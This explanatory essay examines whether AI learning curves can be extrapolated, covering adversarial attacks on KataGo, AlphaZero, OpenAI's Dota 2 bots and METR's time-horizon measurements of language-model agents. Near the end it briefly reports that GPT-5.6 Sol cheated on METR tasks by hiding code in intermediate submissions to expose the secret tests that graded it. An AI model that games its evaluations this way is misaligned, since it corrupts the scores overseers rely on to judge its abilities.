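A rating system assumes that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will beat C. Here amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so no set of ratings can describe all three results. The 2017 learning curves measured strength against similar programs. They could rise smoothly while a serious weakness remained, because an opponent trained the same way would seldom exploit it.

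More training has not removed the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. A new adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even with a large amount of search.
- The researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but a newly trained one won 81% of games against it at a superhuman setting, using less than 5% as much computing power.
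- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer. It lost to ring attacks too.

Both kinds of extra training largely protected KataGo against the attacks used in that training, but not against new ones. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness, because training only against similar opponents gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions. People easily learn to avoid the trap, so the weakness isn't due to the difficulty of Go.

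### From Go to other games and to mathematics

By December 2017, DeepMind had extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) called the new version AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. In chess, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none against Stockfish, a leading program that people had refined over many years.

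This result contradicted a pessimistic forecast from weeks earlier. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had argued that such a program would probably lose to Stockfish on equal hardware, and that chess programs might play best with no neural network. After the match, the commenter estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much raw processing power as Stockfish, which might explain its whole margin of victory. That was a fair objection to the match, but in 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network because it made the program stronger.

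The method's gains varied by game. *truth from zero* (2017), a blog post about AlphaZero, puts AlphaZero's lead over the best human players at more than 1,500 rating points in Go and shogi but less than 700 in chess. Its score against the chess engine Stockfish corresponds to a lead of only about 100 points. The curve in Go was therefore a poor guide to the size of the improvement, even for another board game with exact rules.

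Video games with hidden information were harder to master from scratch. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a war game in which players see only part of the map, began by imitating human games. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the debate, counts this in Hanson's favour. It makes the same claim about OpenAI's Dota 2 bots, but those learned by self-play.

In a commentary published with the AlphaGo Zero paper, computer scientist Satinder Singh suggested that reinforcement learning can produce far stronger systems than methods that depend on human experts, as Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would help with other structured problems, such as protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold did later predict protein structures very accurately, but it learned mainly from structures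 that biologists had already determined by experiment. Nobody had a fast, exact simulator of folding to train on, as AlphaGo Zero had with the rules of Go.

Mathematics has turned out to be much more like Go, because a computer can check a numerical answer or a formal proof. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and trained on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had raised a language model's score on a difficult school competition from 16% to 71%. It had not first trained the model on worked examples of reasoning. Later language models trained in similar ways have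 since done research mathematics.

These models are also a better test of the 2017 dispute than AlphaGo Zero, because their abilities are broad. Most are mainly one large network of a standard type, which counts against Hanson's expectation that broad ability would require a complicated combination of many tools. His 2019 estimate that human-level AI was at least a century away now looks far too long. But the models first learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and they need far more computing power than Yudkowsky expected. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives Hanson the better record on computing power, and concludes that neither man was clearly right about the importance of human knowledge. Whether one AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world remains disputed, and AlphaGo Zero's curve is weak evidence either way.

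The exact rules of Go gave AlphaGo Zero an error-free score for each of its 4.9 million training games and a way to try out moves without consequences. A proof checker provides the same kind of score for mathematics. MuZero's search used a learned model instead of the rules, but MuZero still had a simulator in which to play as many games as it needed. Managing a company offers neither advantage. The results take years to arrive and depend on much besides the manager's decisions, and the manager can't rerun the same company to try different ones.

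## OpenAI's Dota 2 bots: a straight line over five months, then the full game

Two months before DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, the AI laboratory OpenAI published a learning curve for another program that learned by playing against itself, a bot for the video game Dota 2. In the full game, two teams of five players each try to destroy the other's base. The bot played only a reduced form, with one player on each side. On 11 August 2017 it beat Danylo "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, on stage at The International, the game's annual championship. Five days later, OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) charted the best bot's skill rating over time. OpenAI called the graph "surprisingly linear" and took this to mean that the team had improved the bot exponentially.

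### A bot that people kept changing

OpenAI also listed the bot's results against people. The ratings in the table are in MMR, which Dota 2 uses to measure players' skill. At the time, 15% of players were below 1,500, 58% were below 3,000 and 99.99% were below 7,500.

| Date in 2017 | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Scripted enemy in a simple test | First results from reinforcement learning |
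| 8 May | Tester rated 1,500 | Tester says he is improving faster than the bot |
| Early June | Tester rated 1,500 | Bot wins |
| 30 June | Tester rated 3,000 | Bot wins most games |
| 8 July | Semi-professional rated 7,500 | Bot barely gets its first win |
| 7 August | Three current or former professionals | Bot wins 8 of 9 games |
| 9 August | Arteezy, a top professional | Bot wins 10–0 |
| 10 August | Sumail, the top one-against-one player | Bot wins 6–0 |
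| 11 August | Dendi | Bot wins 2–0 |

The tester's remark in May invited an extrapolation too, a pessimistic one. About a month later he lost to the bot.

The chart is an across-version curve. Each point shows the best bot the team had at the time, and OpenAI attributed the gains to new features, better algorithms and larger scale. The team was still adjusting the bot during the week of the tournament. The professional player Pajkatt won a game by buying a magic wand unusually early, which no opponent had done against the bot before, so OpenAI added the item to those its bots could buy early in training. Two days later, a new version played very well except in the first wave of fighting. The engineers used Monday's bot for that wave and the new one for the rest, and finished 20 minutes before Arteezy arrived.

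The smooth climb also depended on rewards that people had designed, which gave the bot points for kills and other useful results as well as for winning. OpenAI (2018) later described an experiment that rewarded a bot only for winning or losing. That bot learned about ten times more slowly, partly levelled off midway and reached a rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best bot.

But the bots could learn a good deal without help. One employee left a two-against-two bot training over a holiday and came back to find that it had learned creep blocking, an opening manoeuvre that OpenAI had used a special reward to teach in the one-against-one game.

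### What the straight line meant in games won

OpenAI measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. According to Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, OpenAI's main paper on the project, a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. TrueSkill assumes that performance varies from game to game along a bell curve, so the chance of winning with a lead of d points is roughly

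Φ(d / 9.9)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

If the 2017 ratings used the same scale and a bot gained 8.3 points in every period, its share of wins against the version it started from would go from 50% to 80%, 95% and then 99.4%. Its odds of winning would go from 1:1 to 4:1, 20:1 and then about 170:1. "Exponential" fairly describes those odds, but "steady" describes the same results equally well, because each version would beat the one just before it by the same margin.

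The bot of 11 August won 60% of its games against the bot of 10 August, which corresponds to a lead of about 2.5 points on this scale. After ten days of gains that size, a bot would beat its starting version more than 99% of the time.

Progress against people was less even. The bot took most of June to get from beating a player rated 1,500 to beating one rated 3,000, then won a game against a player rated 7,500 eight days later. After losing 6–0 to the 10 August bot, Sumail won two of three games against the 9 August version. The two versions were about three rating points apart, so the newer one would be expected to win about 62% of games between them. Nine games are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a small difference in strength between bots could matter a lot to a particular human opponent.

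### A thousand games against visitors

Sumail called the bot unbeatable. OpenAI then let visitors at The International try to beat it by any means. Over more than 1,000 games, visitors found three kinds of trick that worked. One was to get the bot's creeps, small soldiers that the game controls, to chase the player around the map. Dozens eventually joined the chase, and the bot's tower slowly fell. Another was to buy two particular items for extra speed and get an early kill. The third required more skill, but several strong players killed the bot at the start by landing three to five spells in quick succession.

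The rating could not reveal these weaknesses because OpenAI calculated it from simulated games between bots. If no bot lured creeps around the map, a bot could reach the top of the scale without being able to respond to that tactic. KataGo, the Go program that loses to an otherwise weak opponent, had a similar blind spot. OpenAI had already seen the problem in March 2017, when its first agent beat other bots but got confused against people. The agent began to beat people only after the team varied the characters' health, speed and other properties in training.

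OpenAI thought it could fix the tricks one at a time in the one-against-one game, as it had with the magic wand. It expected this approach to fail in the full game, where unfamiliar situations are normal.

### From one player to five

In the full game, each player chooses one of more than a hundred heroes, characters with different abilities. Most of the map is hidden, and a bot makes about 20,000 decisions in a typical match. Morris (2017) reports that Elon Musk, who backed OpenAI, called the August 2017 result the first defeat of the world's best players in a competitive esport, and described such games as "vastly more complex" than chess and Go. That description fits the full game better than the one-against-one game the bot had played. The bot also reacted in 67 milliseconds on average, while people typically take about 250 to react to something they see. OpenAI acknowledged that such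 advantages matter most with one player on each side.

Many researchers doubted that the same methods would work for five players. In August 2017, Irpan wrote in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that current approaches could not solve Dota 2, and that computers would need new ideas to play it even competently. OpenAI had at first expected much the same. But Jonathan Raiman, one of its researchers, told Synced (2018) that even before the match with Dendi, the team had begun to think the same algorithm might work for the full game with enough computers.

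Raiman's colleagues were extrapolating from the success of a method rather than from the line on the chart. By extending the line, they could only have predicted a stronger one-against-one bot, because training on a new game started again from random play.

The new system, OpenAI Five, ran a copy of the same neural network for each of its five heroes. It first beat a simple scripted bot in April 2018, and by June it had won two of its first three games against a semi-professional team. The rules were still much easier than normal. According to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*, both teams had to use the same five heroes. OpenAI said it aimed to beat top professionals at The International in August with only the choice of heroes restricted, but warned that it might not succeed.

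Berner and colleagues list the major matches that followed:

| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost by OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret (private) | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars, at The International | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium (private) | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports (private) | 4–0 |
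| 1 February 2019 | Alliance (private) | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the reigning world champions | 2–0 |

### The defeats of August 2018

Before The International, outsiders were more confident in the bots than OpenAI was. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 48 forecasters answering *Will OpenAI Five win the majority of its DotA 2 matches* at the tournament put the chance at 89%. The writer gwern noted at the time that an internal OpenAI poll put the chance of winning below 50%. OpenAI's staff had good reason for caution, since they had just watched the bots lose to Team Secret.

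OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) describes both defeats as close and says the bots had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes. The Outline described the bots as "soundly defeated". The bots fought well in individual battles but made odd decisions once they fell behind, such as using an important spell with no enemies nearby. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* adds that both human teams amused themselves by trapping the bots in situations they could not escape.

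Four days before the first match, OpenAI had removed a rule that gave every hero its own invulnerable courier to deliver items. The extra couriers had let the bots attack almost without pause, because healing items kept arriving. OpenAI did not think the change explained the defeats. The bots' record against Team Secret supports this, since they had lost two of three games under the old rule.

Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, said after the defeats that the learning curves had not yet levelled off. He had also said that the bots usually surpassed a team a week or two after reaching its level. Gwern gave the bots "decent odds" of winning at the next International, but wondered whether more training would fix some faults but create others.

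### Ten months of training and one restart

OpenAI kept the same algorithm and trained for longer. According to OpenAI (2019), the bots trained with eight times more computing power than they had used by The International, and their experience rose from 10,000 to 45,000 years of play. The April 2019 version won 99.9% of its games against the August 2018 version, which corresponds to a lead of about 30 rating points. This somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because the older version was playing a newer edition of the game than the one it had trained on.

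The same problem affected the whole learning curve. Berner and colleagues rated each new version against a pool of 83 fixed opponents, mostly earlier versions of OpenAI Five. Random play had a rating of 0, and the version that beat OG had a rating of 254. Each new version mainly played opponents within about 10 points of its own rating, so the gap between 0 and 254 was calculated through a long chain of comparisons. All of them played the latest edition of the game, which favoured the versions that had trained on it. The ratings showed reliably that the bots were beating their predecessors, but only matches against people could show how well a bot rated 254 played against humans.

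OpenAI Five's learning curve flattened. Its rating climbed to about 200 early in training and gained the last 54 points much more slowly. Berner and colleagues suggest that learning to beat bad players consistently is easier than learning to beat good ones.

The curve also mixed within-run and across-version progress. OpenAI trained one network for ten months but altered the network or the game more than twenty times, at one point more than tripling the network's size. It used a technique it called surgery to keep the skills already learned. The altered network eventually plateaued. OpenAI then trained a new one from scratch, called Rerun, with the final design and rules. In two months, using about a fifth of the computing power, Rerun reached a win rate of over 98% against the final OpenAI Five, and it was still improving when OpenAI stopped it. The plateau therefore came from the network's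 history, not from a limit of the algorithm. However, Rerun's faster progress depended on what the team had learned during the first ten months.

In early training, processing eight times as much data at each step got the bots to a rating of 175 only about 2.5 times as fast, so it took roughly three times as much computing in total. Berner and colleagues had hoped for a proportional speedup. They suspected that larger batches would help more later in training, but they did not test this.

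### Seventeen heroes out of 117

OpenAI Five never played the complete game. It could use only 17 of the 117 heroes and could not use items that let a player control several units at once. It still relied on hand-written rules to buy items and control its courier.

OpenAI's attempt to add heroes is a small case of misleading extrapolation within the project. Going from 5 heroes to 18 had barely slowed training, so OpenAI expected the same for larger numbers. It spent several weeks training with up to 25. The bots' play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match against OG.

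Later that year, Berner and colleagues compared early training with 17 heroes and with 80. Progress was only about 20% slower with 80, and they hypothesised that a bot could reach a similarly high level with that many heroes in about 20% more time. They cautioned that the slowdown might get worse later in training. The 25-hero attempt is a reason to take that caution seriously, because its early stages had also gone well and the difficulty appeared near the top skill level.

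Choosing heroes would also have become harder. In the first two games of the match on 5 August 2018, OpenAI Five chose its team by estimating its chance of winning for every possible pair of teams. There were about 11 million pairs with 18 heroes, and there would have been about 22 quadrillion with 117. Irpan thought a program could learn to choose well without checking them all, but OpenAI never had to show this.

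### How the forecasts fared

OpenAI missed its August 2018 target but beat a professional team in private six weeks later and the world champions, OG, within eight months. Brockman's "week or two" was too short, judging by the eight weeks between the defeat by Team Secret and the first win over another professional team. Gwern was right about the direction, although the win over OG came at an event that OpenAI organised, four months before the next International.

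Irpan's 2017 prediction that Dota 2 needed new ideas turned out to be wrong, at least for the restricted game. OpenAI had expected the same and was surprised to find that the game mainly required scale. Metaculus forecasts were too optimistic about OpenAI Five but too pessimistic about StarCraft II. The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat* was that an AI would impressively defeat a StarCraft II professional in August 2019, but it happened in January of that year.

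The inference from one player to five was therefore broadly right, but the first chart gave little idea of how much more time and computing power the full game would take. The one-against-one bot took about five months to go from its first results to beating professionals. Beating the world champions took another 20 months. OpenAI measured computing power in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. The one-against-one bot used 8 of these, according to OpenAI (2018), and OpenAI Five had used about 770 by the match against OG, nearly a hundred times as many. The figure of 770 covers only the updates to the network, which made up about 30% of the cost of training. Rerun needed 150, so discovering the right design along the way accounted for much of the extra computing power.

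OpenAI also opened the bots to the public for four days in April 2019. Irpan predicted somebody would find a strategy the bots couldn't handle, as visitors had in 2017. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.0% without the 3,140 that its opponents abandoned. The first human win came in game 459, and one team won ten times, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Brockman said nobody had found the kind of easy trick that beats hand-programmed bots. The full-game bots were harder to exploit than the one-against-one bot, though a few teams learned to beat them.

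OG, the world champions, had played only two games against OpenAI Five. Afterwards, OG's N0tail said the team would win at least one game out of five, and would win very reliably if it could play fifty. OpenAI retired OpenAI Five from competition, so OG never got to play a longer series.

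## AI agents on long tasks: single models level off while newer models go further

After OpenAI's main Dota 2 network stopped improving, a new network with the final design passed it within two months. AI agents that write software have followed a similar pattern. Such an agent is a language model inside a scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools and control code that lets it run programs and read the results. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that agents made much faster early progress than human experts at research engineering but gained less from additional hours. Newer models have since gone well beyond the level at which those agents stalled.

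### Four times the human score, then half

In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave agents and people the same seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. Each problem came with a starting solution and an automatic score for improving it. In one, the goal was to make a training script run faster. Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They scored above zero in 82% of these attempts and matched or beat the researchers' own strong solution in 24%.

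An agent can spend a fixed number of hours on one long run or on several short ones. Wijk and colleagues therefore used best-of-k scoring, in which k attempts share the time and only the best one counts. For example, an agent could split 32 hours into sixteen two-hour runs. The human result for 32 hours also combines separate attempts, so it is not the result of one person working for 32 hours without a break.

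| Total time per problem | Best agent's score compared with the human experts' |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 times as high |
| 8 hours | Slightly lower |
| 32 hours | Half as high |

Each fourfold increase in the number of attempts improves an agent's best score by less than the one before. If an agent's scores average 50 with a standard deviation of about 10, the best of 4 attempts will average about 60, the best of 16 about 68 and the best of 64 about 73. The same is true of people, but four experts probably differ more in their ideas than several runs of one model do. Picking the best attempt also requires a reliable score, which RE-Bench provides and most research projects don't.

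The agents did far better than the experts in the first two hours, but extrapolating from that lead would have been misleading. Between two and eight hours, the experts' score grew by a factor more than four times as large as the agents' did. The early lead probably reflected speed more than skill. An agent can often write a program in one go and has less to look up, while a person may spend the first hour understanding the code.

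It was fair to describe the best public agents of 2024 as good for quick jobs and unsuited to long ones, but this did not hold for their successors. An observer who saw only the results at 8 and 32 hours could therefore have made the opposite mistake and concluded that language models in general were unsuited to long jobs.

METR included RE-Bench in a larger set of software tasks it uses to compare models. METR (2026) wrote in January that even an expanded version of this set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. The eight-hour problems that had slowed the 2024 agents were no longer near the limit of what models could do.

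METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a more recent pilot study, compared two generations of models hour by hour. METR randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, both made by Anthropic, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a training script. The people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The study measured people working with models, so it does not show how either model would have done alone.

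### How METR measures a time horizon

RE-Bench's seven problems are too few, and too similar in length, to compare a model from 2019 with one from 2026. For that METR uses the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

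1. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An agent attempts each task six times. METR checks whether it succeeded and whether it cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve for the chance of success on a task that takes people time t:

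p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the chance of success is 50%. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a half-hour one, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. An agent's success rate on two-hour tasks is about 50% on average, but it varies widely from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, and among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore depends on which tasks METR chose as well as on the model.

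### Doubling times and the newest measurements

The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. It predicted that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month. Others used the trend for bolder forecasts. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, considered it the best benchmark available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

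In January 2026 METR revised its estimates, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The last two columns below project the revised doubling times forward from OpenAI's o3, which was released in April 2025 and had a revised horizon of 121 minutes. A month here means 167 working hours.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year | Date of a one-month horizon |
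|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times | September 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times | July 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times | November 2026 |

Changing the starting year moves the forecast by almost two years, so the predicted date depends heavily on whether the recent, steeper trend is expected to last or is treated as a temporary departure from the long-run trend.

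The new tasks also made the trend line steeper, although the models stayed the same. On the revised set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, the earlier model, fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for the later GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023.

The newest estimates are much less certain than the early ones:

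| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | Near the limit of the tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | No robust estimate |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because too few tasks are hard enough. When a model solves nearly every task, its few failures determine where the fitted curve crosses 50%. Understanding AI reports that METR's David Rein publicly stressed how noisy this estimate is. By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long.

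In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the secret tests that would grade it. METR's estimate for the model is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. Some of the apparent progress in the highest estimate would have come from exploiting the scoring, as with Eurisko's rule H59.

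Even with this much noise, forecasters have underestimated how fast the horizon would grow. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. Cotra had started from the long-run trend and raised the result only a little to account for faster recent growth.

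METR has since added tasks that take people far longer. In the title of METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". Some of these capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

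### A sigmoid through the same points

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to METR's original estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025.

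A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR had estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The fitted curve therefore implied that horizons would level off at roughly 200 minutes.

The sigmoid fitted the data closely, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so a difference of 13 minutes is weak evidence about which shape is right. The sigmoid also had an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested both curves only on the points used to fit them.

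The two sides also measured errors differently. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 10% error the same weight for any model. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizon in minutes and minimised squared errors, so a 10% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max counts about a thousand times as much as a 10% error for the first GPT-4, whose horizon was 5 minutes. The sigmoid therefore depends mostly on the last few models, whose horizons happened to rise roughly in a straight line.

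METR rejects the logistic curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that when only the left side of such a curve is visible, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, including one of 200 minutes, but not evidence that no ceiling exists. Ge and colleagues were right that the data available then could not rule one out.

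They also proposed a more careful model, in which the horizon is the product of two parts:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b is the base model's ability and r is the quality of its reasoning, the step-by-step problem solving that developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Each follows its own sigmoid, and the γs set their relative weights. In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off, assuming no new breakthrough as large as reasoning.

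There was already some evidence against the single sigmoid when it appeared. On 19 December 2025, METR had published an estimate of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models. The interval for that estimate began at 110 minutes, so the result alone did not refute a ceiling of 200 minutes. Opus 4.6 was much stronger evidence, because the bottom of its interval was above five hours. METR's revised tasks had raised the estimates for recent models by at most 55%, far too little to explain a horizon of 12 hours.

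The two-part forecast was also too low, as was the rival exponential, even before the two curves were due to separate. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes had doubled every 196 days, it would have reached about 6.4 hours by early July 2026. Opus 4.6 had roughly twice that in February, and Mythos Preview had at least 16 hours by May.

METR's older tasks are too short for the newest models, so its time horizons cannot establish what has happened since July. Other evidence points away from a plateau. After examining Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, before its release, METR (2026) judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of how it did on a task about training a small language model quickly. The November update, which describes rapid improvement, came more than four months after the forecasts were supposed to diverge. That is a short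 period, and a sigmoid with a higher ceiling could still fit everything observed so far.

Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of continued exponential growth were. They called such growth plausible and did not present their own curve as a firm prediction. Their data ended just before an acceleration, which shows that forecasts of a plateau can be fragile too.

### How flattening curves add up to a rising one

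Suppose that a company releases three models a year apart, and that each is twice as good as the one before but approaches its own ceiling at the same speed. Their scores on a long task might look like this:

| Hours of work | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 39 | 79 |
| 2 | 32 | 63 | 126 |
| 4 | 43 | 86 | 173 |
| 8 | 49 | 98 | 196 |
| 16 | 50 | 100 | 200 |

Each column is a within-run curve, in which doubling the time from 8 to 16 hours raises the score by about 2%. Each row is an across-version curve, in which the score doubles every year. The line through the best result available at each date is called an envelope. A user who wants a score of 90 will not get it by running Model A for longer, but will get it from Model B in less than five hours.

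Small improvements in accuracy per step can also greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. Suppose that a task has many steps, that each step has the same independent chance of success, and that one uncorrected mistake ruins the task. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5% the number is 138, and at 99.9% it is 693. Sinha and colleagues used this reasoning to show that shrinking gains in accuracy per step can produce exponential growth in task length. A plot of accuracy per step can therefore level off just below 100% while task length is still growing rapidly.

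Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so their chances of success do not fall this mechanically. The 2025 time-horizon paper attributes much of the growth to models becoming more reliable and better at reasoning, using tools and adapting to mistakes. These improvements all matter more on long tasks than on short ones.

Ge and colleagues also considered ability as the product of several techniques' contributions, each following a sigmoid. With k techniques whose inflection points are evenly spaced, ability at first grows like e^(kx), where x is time. Each technique stops contributing to growth as it matures, so with five techniques the growth rate falls from about 5 to 4, then 3 and so on, until the last one levels off. Ability can look exponential for a long time, but it stays exponential only if new techniques arrive about as fast as the old ones level off.

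They say larger models and more data drove progress until about 2023, then training for reasoning took over. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so more computing power to generate and check attempts produces more training material in mathematics and programming.

Some of these gains cannot be repeated. A company that raises the share of its computing power used for reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% increases that share fiftyfold, but can then at most double it. After that, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power. The fast doubling times since 2024 may partly reflect a one-off shift of this kind, which would be a reason to give more weight to the long-run trend.

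If AI does more of the research, research effort may have the opposite effect, even if no agent modifies its own code. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who studies how AI could speed up its own development, separates three links: better models do more research work, more research work increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the first link has turned out much stronger than he expected. The second is less certain because researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and a shortage could still slow them down. On the third, he argues that some recent progress came because advances had become easier to find, as in reinforcement learning. According to Mowshowitz (2026), METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before.

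The envelope therefore depends on people and companies continuing to supply computing power, training problems and ideas. A straight line on METR's chart reflects their past success at this, and anyone who extends it is assuming that they will keep succeeding at the same pace.

### Errors in the human times

METR's scale is based on how long tasks take humans, and the longest times are mostly estimates. Of the 31 revised tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a reanalysis, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

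The doubling time is more reliable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error can change the slope only if it differs between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR introduced such an error by using stronger people for the harder tasks. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would probably be underestimating the growth.

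The statistician William Fithian found that the scale is uneven in another way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), he reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises almost in a straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

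Part of the rapid growth after GPT-4, whose revised horizon is about 3.5 minutes, may come from crossing this easy stretch. But that doesn't explain the later growth from one hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 to more than five hours for Opus 4.5 that November, because that whole range lies in the harder part of the scale.

### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can usually check. METR calls them much "cleaner" than real work, because most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that nobody has fully written down. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and someone who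 already knows the code would be faster.

The research group Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its index of general capabilities, on real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The writer Ramez Naam makes the sharpest version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares forecasts based on METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI handles their employees' work. An estimate puts METR's 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which would put OpenAI's at about 12 minutes and Google's at about 9.

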